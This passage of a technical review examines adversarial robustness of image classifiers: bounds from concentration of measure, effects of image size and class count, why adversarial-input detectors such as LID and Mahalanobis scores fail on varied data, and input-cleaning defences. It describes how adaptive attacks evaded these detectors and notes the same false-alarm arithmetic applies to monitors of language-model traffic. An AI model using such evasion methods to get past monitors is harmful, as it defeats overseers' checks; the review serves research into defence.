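The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 8/255, its upper bound on the share of safe images is about 500%, which rules nothing out. Shafahi and colleagues also give a tighter version that accounts for how little of the cube each class occupies. If the classes divide the cube equally and each fills its part evenly, this version guarantees adversarial examples at 8/255 for about 13% of images with ten classes and about 23% with 1,000. Neither figure depends on the number of pixels, so for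 the most common kind of attack, the theorem suggests that more classes make defence harder, but not that more pixels do.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the cube with a generative model, which turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers into an image. They assumed the generator is smooth, so that moving the list by 1 moves the image by at most L. Their proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains it, among all regions with a given probability, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability when you add every point within a fixed distance. If no class has more than half of the images, then even with flat boundaries most lists lie within 2 of another class. Over 80% of images are therefore within 2L of a different label, while the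 typical length of an image grows as √d.

But d is the number of random numbers the generator needs, not the number of pixels, so taking the same photographs with a better camera need not change it. Fawzi and colleagues used d = 100 for CIFAR-10. Their theorem implied that an attacker can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images by changing each by no more than 10% of its length. The adversarially trained network they tested could be fooled by changes of only 0.2%. The theorem therefore allows networks about fifty times as robust, so it can't explain why that one did so badly.

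### Why photographs may escape the theorems

Enlarging an image doesn't have to make it harder to defend. If each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, a classifier can average each block back into one pixel and classify the image as before. Averaging can't increase the largest change to any value, so the classifier has the same robust accuracy at the same ℓ∞ budget. Similarly, a classifier that first averages real high-resolution photographs down to 32×32 will be at least as robust as it is on the 32×32 versions. It might miss details that a better classifier would use, but extra resolution can't lower the best robust accuracy possible in principle.

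Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own theory. They described a class of images for which robustness has no fundamental link to the number of pixels, and argued that vulnerability comes mainly from how the data is distributed. Xiong and colleagues report that when Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to the size of CIFAR-10 images, networks were still more robust on the digits than on CIFAR-10. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this test inconclusive because enlarged digits are so simple.

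The theorem about the cube also assumes that U is not enormous. If the images of a class are packed into a tiny part of the cube, U has to be huge, and the bound on safe images becomes useless. Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed in this way, with its volume shrinking exponentially as the number of values grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether photographs meet this condition. They drew the smallest box they could around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and calculated

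λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. With 27,648 values per image, a λ of 2.91 means the box fills about one part in 10^35,000 of the cube. The theorem about the cube implies something about perturbations of the size that fool these networks only if λ is below about 0.0003.

The estimate is rough. To get enough images to measure a box in so many dimensions, the team made dozens of altered copies of each original by rotating, cropping and compressing it. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the theorem to apply. Tight packing also doesn't guarantee robustness, because two tightly packed classes can lie next to each other.

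In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. The classes were further apart than twice the usual attack budget, ε. If every cat picture differs from every dog picture by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value, no image can be within ε of both, so a classifier that labels all of the attacked images correctly must exist. This guarantee covers only the images in the dataset, and training may not find such a classifier. Xiong and colleagues describe a proof that when classes are well separated and the classifier is linear, robustness no longer requires more training examples as the number of pixel values grows.

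Other researchers have estimated the concentration of real datasets directly. According to Xiong and colleagues, two such studies of MNIST and CIFAR-10 found that the highest possible robustness was well above what the best networks had achieved. A third study accounted for uncertain labels on some images, and its estimate for CIFAR-10 was closer to the networks' results. None of the three studies used images as large as ImageNet's.

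### What happens to trained networks

Real networks may still become less robust as images get larger, even if better networks are possible. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied untrained networks with standard random starting weights. Engineers scale these weights by about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, to keep the size of the network's output steady. An attacker who moves every value then has an effect that grows as √d, as in the linear example. Unlike in that example, the signal doesn't grow as well, because random weights don't line up with any class.

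Training could correct this. Xiong and colleagues report that, in the same study, penalising large gradients during training reduced the effect of image size. Researchers have continued to prove results about untrained networks, for instance in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), but these results can't show how trained networks behave.

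In the most thorough experiment on trained networks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, so that only the resolution changed. They trained 192 networks, covering three datasets, four network designs, and four conditions: no defence, adversarial training, and two methods of cleaning the input. For each network, they measured how much an attacker had to change the images to make it misclassify 90% of the ones it had classified correctly.

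The table shows the most robust network for each dataset at the smallest and largest sizes. "Change per value" is the square root of the mean squared change, and "total distance" is the corresponding ℓ2 distance for the whole image.

| Dataset | Task | Change per value, 64×64 | Change per value, 400×400 | Total distance, 64×64 | Total distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 15 kinds of vegetable seed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
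| Food-30 | 30 kinds of food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | which of 10 AI generators made the image | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images needed much smaller changes per value, but the total distance grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. It would have stayed about the same if concentration of measure worked as it does in the cube. If the networks had kept their robustness per value, the distance would have grown more than sixfold, because the larger images have 39 times as many values.

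Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call image size a fundamental factor, but leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. The averaging argument suggests it is the design, since a network that first shrank its input to 64×64 would have kept roughly the robustness seen at that size. That network would also have lost some clean accuracy, which was generally higher on the larger images. The fine details that help a network classify images may be the ones an attacker can most easily change. This would fit the large drop on ResynthDB, where the traces left by an image generator are presumably faint.

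Another possible cause is that the number of training images stayed the same at every resolution. VegSeed has only 300 images per class before any are set aside for testing. Schmidt and colleagues' sample-complexity theorem would predict a loss of robustness here even if geometry played no other part.

The advantage of adversarial training grew with image size on one dataset and shrank on another. On Food-30, fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 took a mean squared change 23 times as large as fooling an undefended one at 64×64, and 33 times as large at 400×400. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell from about 7 to 4.

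Comparisons between datasets are harder to interpret. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that two black-box attacks needed much smaller perturbations against CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models than against ImageNet models. This seems to contradict the idea that large images are easier to attack, but a larger image has room for a larger total change, and ImageNet also has different classes.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

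CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, and RobustBench uses the same perturbation budget for both. Several training methods appear on both leaderboards with the same WideResNet-70-16 network. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Images added in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3% / 57.1% | 60.9% / 30.0% | 27 points |
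| Extra images from outside the dataset (2020) | 91.1% / 65.9% | 69.2% / 36.9% | 29 points |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 88.5% / 64.2% | 63.6% / 34.6% | 30 points |
| 50 million synthetic (2023) | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.66% | 28 points |

The 50 million synthetic images narrowed the gap in clean accuracy from 24 points to 18, but the gap in robust accuracy hardly moved.

Part of the robust gap exists because the CIFAR-100 network is less accurate even without an attack. In the last row, the attack fools the CIFAR-10 network on 24% of the images it had classified correctly, and the CIFAR-100 network on 43%. If the attack had fooled both on 24%, the CIFAR-100 network would have had 57% robust accuracy. Lower clean accuracy therefore explains about half of the 28-point gap, and greater vulnerability explains the other half.

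The number of classes is not necessarily the cause of either half, because CIFAR-100 also has fewer real training images per class than CIFAR-10 (500 against 5,000). Synthetic images don't fully remove this difference, because the generator also has fewer real images of each class to learn from.

### Changing only the number of classes

Several studies have varied the number of classes within one dataset. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained ordinary networks on the first few classes of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, then on progressively more classes. Robustness tended to fall as the number of classes rose, though the results were noisy. Each class kept all its images, so a shortage of images per class can't explain the decline.

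*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead fixed the training set at 10,000 images, so adding classes left fewer images in each. Robustness again fell as the number of classes grew, but the only attack tested was FGSM, which is weak.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of classes. The researchers kept CIFAR-10's images and changed only the labels, merging some of the ten classes into one class called "other". They picked one class, such as cats, and counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of that class, so the scored task was the same however many labels the network had. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were significantly more robust, even when their clean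 accuracy was slightly lower.

The theory predicts a small effect. In the model used by Fawzi and colleagues, with equally common classes, the limit on the average distance to another class is proportional to

log(4π log K) / √(2 log K)

where K is the number of classes. This gives 1.57 for 10 classes, 1.34 for 100 and 1.20 for 1,000. Multiplying the number of classes by a hundred therefore lowers the limit by less than a quarter.

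More classes also give a smaller target to an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem about the cube to this case. If every class fills at least a thousandth of the cube, aiming at a chosen class adds no more than about 1.5 to the ℓ2 distance, whatever the image size. Their theorem has the same unrealistic assumptions as the original, but in their experiments the extra change needed for a chosen label also shrank as the images got larger.

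Extra classes make the task harder, but splitting a broad class into finer ones may improve robustness, as Xiong and colleagues report. Detailed labels may help a network learn better features, but they also add possible wrong answers during testing. If a network trained on dog breeds only has to answer "dog", an attack that changes its answer from one breed to another no longer counts as a success. Merging labels after training can therefore raise robust accuracy but cannot lower it.

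Robustness also depends on which classes a dataset contains. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured the robust accuracy of each class separately in adversarially trained networks. The largest difference between two classes was 6 points on MNIST and 40 to 50 points on datasets such as CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached 80 points, in a sample of only 12 classes. Such differences between classes help to explain why Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt was so much more robust on Flowers-102 than on CIFAR-100, which has almost the same number of classes.

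## Why do detectors of adversarial inputs fail on varied data?

A detector scores how unusual each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. This works when nearly all attacks score higher than nearly all harmless inputs. Handwritten digits resemble one another, so their scores cluster well below those of attacks. Photographs vary far more, and some harmless ones score as high as an attack. Any threshold then either lets attacks through or flags harmless photographs.

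### Thresholds and overlap

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless inputs form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for attacks form one with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless inputs and 95% of the attacks. If the harmless inputs become more varied and the standard deviation of their scores doubles, while the attack scores stay the same, that threshold flags 12% of the harmless inputs. Raising it to 4.65 brings false positives back to 1%, but the detector then catches only 26% of the attacks.

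Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017, two caught 98% of attacks on digits but only 70% on photographs, at a false positive rate of 40%.

Papers often report the AUROC instead of a detector's true and false positive rates. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 50% is no better than guessing. A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter, where false positives are rare. For example, if the scores for attacks and harmless inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 95.8% would catch only about 55% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

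### A million inputs with 100 attacks

False positives matter so much because attacks are usually rare. For example, a service might receive a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% detection, 1% false positives | 98 | 9,999 | about 1 in 100 |
| 70% detection, 40% false positives | 70 | 399,960 | about 1 in 5,700 |

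Even the detector that did well on digits would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a slower automatic check, but not if it blocks a customer or alerts a member of staff. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one harmless input in 10,000. The same calculation applies to monitors of language-model traffic.

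Many tests are too small to measure a rate that low. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) used 800 harmless photographs from eight ImageNet classes, 400 for training detectors and 400 for testing them. Even if a detector flagged none of the 400 test photographs, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.75% (at 95% confidence), which means 7,500 false alarms in our example. Eight classes also contain much less variety than ImageNet's thousand.

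### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a score based on how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a point. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2^m. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates m from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

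LID(x) = −1 / ( average over i of ln(r_i / r_k) )

A point whose three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 4 has an estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4. The estimate rises to 19 if the distances are 3.6, 3.8 and 4, because in a space with many dimensions, most of the points within a given distance are close to that maximum distance.

Harmless photographs fill a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image slightly out of that region, in directions where real photographs hardly vary. Ma and colleagues therefore expected attacked images to have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They estimated LID at every layer of the network by comparing each image with about 100 harmless ones, then trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to combine the estimates.

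Against the CW attack that Carlini and Wagner had used, the detector's AUROC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. An adaptive version of the attack, designed to lower the LID as well, never evaded the full detector. Ma and colleagues presented the method as a proof of concept, not a finished defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye and colleagues, soon showed how to evade the LID detector. Because LID is hard to differentiate, they ignored it when making adversarial examples and aimed for high confidence, which put the examples well past the class boundary. The detector accepted 97% of these, compared with 98% of unaltered images. One likely reason is that an image deep inside the wrong class has neighbours mostly from that class, while one near the boundary has neighbours from several. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality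 for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) also reported problems with attacks of varying confidence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made for a different network.

LID was therefore unreliable even on small datasets, and according to the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), it also scales poorly to ImageNet under both white-box and black-box attacks. The review puts its false positive rate at around 14.5%. It attributes the poor performance to noise in ImageNet pictures, which makes it harder to find a boundary between harmless and attacked images. This fits the overlap explanation, though ImageNet also differs from small datasets in other ways. The review notes that few detectors had been tested on ImageNet. One that had, feature squeezing, compares the network's answers before and after removing detail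 from the image. It performed badly on ImageNet even against simple attacks.

### Distance from the class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image lies from the nearest class. Let f(x) be the list of features that a layer of the network computes for image x, and μ_c the average of that list over the training images of class c. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

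D(x) = smallest value over all classes c of ( f(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f(x) − μ_c )

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class, and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that usually vary little. If the features were independent, a deviation of 4 would add 4 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 2, but 64 when it is 0.5. As with LID, a logistic regression combines the scores from several layers.

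The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained and tested on the same attack, using a ResNet. BIM is a multi-step version of FGSM, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an input that moves it across a class boundary.

| Attack | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 | LID, CIFAR-10 | LID, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
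| DeepFool | 91.6% | 85.3% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| CW | 95.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 78.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector lost only four points against CW on CIFAR-100, but under the bell-curve assumption this loss would cut its detection rate from 55% to 36% at a 1% false-positive rate. LID scored 82.2% against CW on CIFAR-10, 17 points below the score Ma and colleagues reported on the same dataset with a different network and a different implementation of the attack.

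Lee and colleagues also tested their method on ImageNet and concluded that it could work on large datasets. But they used only FGSM and BIM, the two attacks that nearly every detector in the table catches. Their adaptive test was also limited, because they generated images from scratch to have a low Mahalanobis distance, and the results looked like random noise. A real attacker would start from a photograph and keep the change small.

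The same study contains strong evidence of overlap. Lee and colleagues wanted one score that would catch both attacks and harmless images from outside the classifier's task. They tuned a detector using only CIFAR-10 photographs and FGSM attacks, and chose a threshold that let through 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector then flagged 75.8% of the house numbers in SVHN, 95.5% of the pictures in a reduced version of ImageNet, and 98.1% of a collection of scene photographs. Rejecting these unfamiliar pictures was one of the study's aims, but if the detector were meant only to find attacks, every harmless picture it flagged would be a false alarm.

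In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignored classes detected attacks about as well as the original. The score therefore seems to measure how unusual an image's features are in general, and an image can be unusual without being an attack or getting a wrong label.

More classes may cause a separate problem, because the detector has to estimate the covariance matrix Σ from data. With 512 features, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by using one matrix for all classes. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) describes a newer distance-based detector that matched or beat older ones on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and BIM, but did worse than the 2018 Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 against CW and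 DeepFool. The paper suggests that the newer detector's covariance estimates became unstable with so many features and classes. The attacks in the CIFAR-100 comparison were also harder, so the results don't show how much the extra classes contributed.

### Attacks missing from the training data

These detectors all learn from examples of attacks, but a real attacker may use an attack that wasn't among them. Lee and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on other attacks. On CIFAR-100, LID's AUROC against BIM fell from 96.9% to 55.8%, close to guessing, while the Mahalanobis detector's fell by only half a point. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

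A detector can even do worse than guessing. The dropout detector flags an input when randomly thinned copies of the network give different outputs for it. When Ma and colleagues trained it on a single-step attack and tested it on a 50-step attack, its AUROC was 2.65%, meaning that it nearly always rated attacked images as more normal than harmless ones. They suggest that the longer attack pushes an image so far into the wrong class that the thinned copies all give the same wrong answer.

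LID did well in that experiment, with an AUROC of 93.3% against CW on CIFAR-10 after training on the single-step attack. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports much worse results. On CIFAR-10, LID trained on FGSM scored 89.3 out of 100 against FGSM but only 66.1 against CW. The drop was even larger on MNIST, a simpler dataset, where the score fell from 91.2 to 29.1.

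### From robust detection to robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust at distance ε/2, though the classifier would take impossibly long to run. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an adversarial example than to classify it correctly, an advantage researchers have often assumed.

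The proof treats the detector and its classifier as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x itself correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The new classifier handles an image x̂, which may have been altered, as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, give that label.
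2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and give the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because the system accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image it finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The system is robust over that whole distance, so any label it gives there is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

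The search makes the classifier impractical. With ε/2 at 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10^2,931 images to check. But the construction needs no extra training data. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of training examples that robustness requires, and it holds however much computation a classifier uses. The bound therefore also applies to detectors, at twice the distance, so a dataset too small for a robust classifier can also be too small for a robust detector.

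Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a computationally inefficient detector robust at ε. This detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2, including harmless images near a class boundary. The ImageNet network AdvXL has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, so a detector built from it would reject at least 13% of harmless photographs that AdvXL labels correctly.

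The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the share of attacks missed and the false positive rate from 100% gives the minimum robust accuracy that the results imply for a classifier at half the distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and compared the implied accuracies with those of the best robust classifiers of 2021. The results for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows four of them, including an early detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel.

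| Detector | Dataset | Tested distance | Implied robust accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier at half the distance, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Classifiers have improved since, but most of these claims still imply more robustness than the best classifiers have achieved. The Mahalanobis detector implies 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, while the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 73.7% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Feature squeezing is an exception, because AdvXL now reaches 70.4% at an ℓ2 distance of 2, four times the 0.5 that the claim implies. This shows only that the claim is possible, and feature squeezing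 did badly in the later ImageNet tests.

Tramèr attributes most of the implausible results to researchers testing against fixed attacks and treating the outcome as if it covered all attacks. Even an adaptive test can be too weak. One team reported that its detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. That is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could have replaced a 3 with an 8.

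Tramèr accepts that the theorem does not rule out a breakthrough in detection, or the possibility that a classifier with unlimited time could be much more robust than today's, but notes that nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by giving it more computation when it classifies an input. Results from certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proven, support the view that robust detection and robust classification are closely matched in difficulty. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

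The theorem also implies that even a detector that raised 9,999 false alarms in the million-input example would be a breakthrough against a fully informed attacker. Suppose a detector added to AdvXL missed only 2% of attacks of any kind within 8/255 and flagged only 1% of harmless photographs. Together with AdvXL's ordinary error of 16.1%, the errors would total at most 19.1%. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier with at least 80.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, ten points above AdvXL's record.

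### Detectors since 2025

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers that describe its frequencies, edges and textures, and trains small classifiers on them. The detector doesn't need access to the network it protects. Its accuracy was at least 97.8% when training and testing used the same attack, and between 86.2% and 99.6% when they used different attacks.

In the test with the lowest of these figures, the problem was the threshold. The AUROC was 99.2%, so the scores still ranked attacks above harmless images almost perfectly, but the threshold learned from one attack was wrong for the other. The tests were also small, with about 1,200 images each. Half of those were harmless, so one false alarm would correspond to about 1,700 in a million harmless inputs. Yang and colleagues included ImageNet pictures, but none of their attacks tried to evade the detector.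 Their mathematical argument assumes that an attack changes an image's features more than those features vary among harmless images of the same kind, which is less likely to hold for varied data.

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) hid the most important words of a text passage one at a time and measured how much the language model's internal summary of the passage changed. On average, the change was about twice as large for attacked passages as for harmless ones. Hiding random words instead gave almost the same ratio, and in about one experiment in nine the attacked passages were no more sensitive than harmless ones. A small network that used the whole pattern of changes detected attacks with over 85% accuracy.

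Tuck and Verma tested GPS on film reviews, business reviews and news articles, with 1,000 test passages per setting. They report that it generalizes to datasets and attacks it was not trained on. Its 85% accuracy was measured against three attacks that targeted the text classifier, not GPS. If GPS were equally accurate on attacked and harmless passages, that rate would mean 150,000 false alarms per million harmless passages.

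*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of harmless ones, instead of judging each input alone. It compares how widely the network's features spread in each set and how they respond to small random noise. To set the threshold, it mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and records how different the halves are. If only 5% of random splits exceed the threshold, a harmless batch from the same source as the reference set has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm.

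Earlier detectors of this type needed large batches. One caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, but only 59% of attacked batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues report detecting nearly every batch of ten at 4/255. They tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including batches in which only a fifth of the images were attacks. This doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which is about single inputs. They also report that the detector withstood an adaptive attack, which is better evidence than FeatureLens or GPS offers. But LID also withstood its inventors' adaptive attack, and other researchers later broke it with a simpler one.

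Batches help against an attacker who sends many adversarial inputs close together. If the 100 attacks in our example arrived in a row, they could fill ten batches of ten, and the detector would probably flag them all, along with about 5,000 harmless batches at the 5% setting. If the attacks were scattered at random through the million inputs, the chance that at least one batch contained two or more of them would be less than 5%. The lowest share of adversarial inputs tested was two in ten.

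The limit on false alarms also depends on harmless traffic still resembling the reference set. Zhou and colleagues warn that their test detects any change in the properties it measures, so a harmless shift in what users send can also trigger it.

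## Why do methods that clean the input do better on digits than on photographs?

A correction method cleans every input before it reaches the classifier. Unlike a detector, it doesn't have to decide which inputs are attacks, so it can't raise a false alarm on an unusual photograph. But it alters harmless photographs too, and may remove detail that the classifier needs. This is less of a problem for handwritten digits, which contain little such detail.

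### Perturbation left in and detail taken out

The basic idea behind most correction methods is projection: replace the input x′ with a nearby image z that has a high probability under a model of natural data, then classify z. One way to write this is

clean(x′) = the z that minimises ‖z − x′‖² − λ · log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of z under the model, and λ controls how strongly the method favours a likely image over one close to the input. The method returns the input unchanged when λ is 0, and returns the most likely image for every input when λ is very large.

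A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose natural images lie close to a flat surface with m dimensions, inside the space of all d pixel values. The method P moves each input to the nearest point on that surface. If the attacker has added δ to an image x, the cleaned image differs from the original by

P(x + δ) − x = Pδ + (Px − x)

The first term is the perturbation that remains after cleaning, and the second is the real detail that cleaning removes, even from unattacked images. Projecting a d-dimensional input onto an m-dimensional surface shrinks a perturbation in a random direction to about √(m/d) of its length, so a surface with more dimensions keeps more detail but also more of the perturbation.

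Reducing the 784 values of a digit to 10 dimensions leaves about 11% of the perturbation, and ten numbers are enough to redraw a readable digit. Reducing the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph to 40 dimensions also leaves about 11%, but forty numbers give only a crude picture. Keeping 768 dimensions would preserve far more detail but leave half of the perturbation. Choosing how many dimensions to keep is even harder for ImageNet, because telling its many dog breeds apart depends on small differences in fur and ears.

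All this assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the cleaning. An attacker who does know can choose a δ that lies along the surface. Then Pδ = δ, so the cleaning removes none of it, on digits or on photographs.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. MagNet, a defence from 2017, used autoencoders trained to reproduce harmless images as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) compares this kind of autoencoder with a new kind. Both compress a digit into 10 numbers and a CIFAR-10 photograph into 40. The table gives accuracy under the CW attack when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence.

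| Dataset and classifier | No attack | Attack, no defence | Plain autoencoder | Their autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 93.6% | 10.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |

The plain autoencoder restores nearly all the accuracy lost to attacks on digits, but almost none for the better CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-56. Vacanti and Van Looveren attribute this to leftover perturbation, since a faithful copy of an attacked image is still close to the attacked image. But lost detail seems to explain their results better. The ResNet-56 scored between 16.2% and 16.6% against three different attacks, and its score didn't change when one of them became three times as strong. Leftover perturbation should have done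 more damage as the attack grew stronger. The ResNet-56 also lost more accuracy than the weaker classifier, as we would expect if it relied on finer detail.

Their remedy was to stop copying pixels. They trained the autoencoder so that the classifier gives the rebuilt image the same class probabilities as the original, by minimising

sum over classes c of M_c(x) · ln( M_c(x) / M_c(x̂) )

M_c(x) is the probability the classifier gives class c for the original image, and M_c(x̂) is the probability for the rebuilt one. The sum is 0 if the classifier gives both images 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and 1.76 if it swaps those probabilities for the rebuilt image. Training needs neither labels nor examples of attacks. The rebuilt photographs look like noise to a person, but the classifier labels most of them correctly, so this method works without projecting onto natural images.

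The autoencoder defence fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Vacanti and Van Looveren let the attacks use gradients from the autoencoder as well, accuracy after cleaning fell to almost 0% on all three datasets, including digits. However, most of the attacked CIFAR-10 images did not fool the classifier without cleaning, and replacing the autoencoder with a copy from earlier in training brought accuracy back to 67.6%. They proposed a vote among several autoencoders, but an attacker who knows all of them could attack them together, as Carlini and Wagner did with the randomly thinned networks of the dropout detector.

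The same autoencoder can also detect attacks by flagging inputs whose class probabilities change a lot after cleaning. Against the informed CW attack, its AUROC stayed above 97% on MNIST digits but was only 77% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Redrawing the image with a generative model

Defense-GAN replaces the autoencoder with a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. For each input, it searches from several random starting points for the list that gives the closest image, then classifies that image instead. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST in the 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues. The search is slow, and generators of this type are hard to train and often fail to produce some kinds of image. If the generator can't produce a particular digit, the search returns an image of a different one.

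*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested newer generators on photographs of faces. The classifier only had to detect whether the person wore glasses, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

| Cleaning method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Generator, search from a neutral start | 97.8% | 10.8% |
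| Generator, search from an encoder's first guess | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| Generator, encoder's guess only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Diffusion model | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The methods that reproduced the faces best gave the least protection, as expected from the two error terms. The attack used stand-in gradients, which work badly against diffusion models, so the last figure is too high.

PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and changes unlikely pixels to more likely values. Nie and colleagues list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95% on clean images and 9% under the same type of attack at 8/255.

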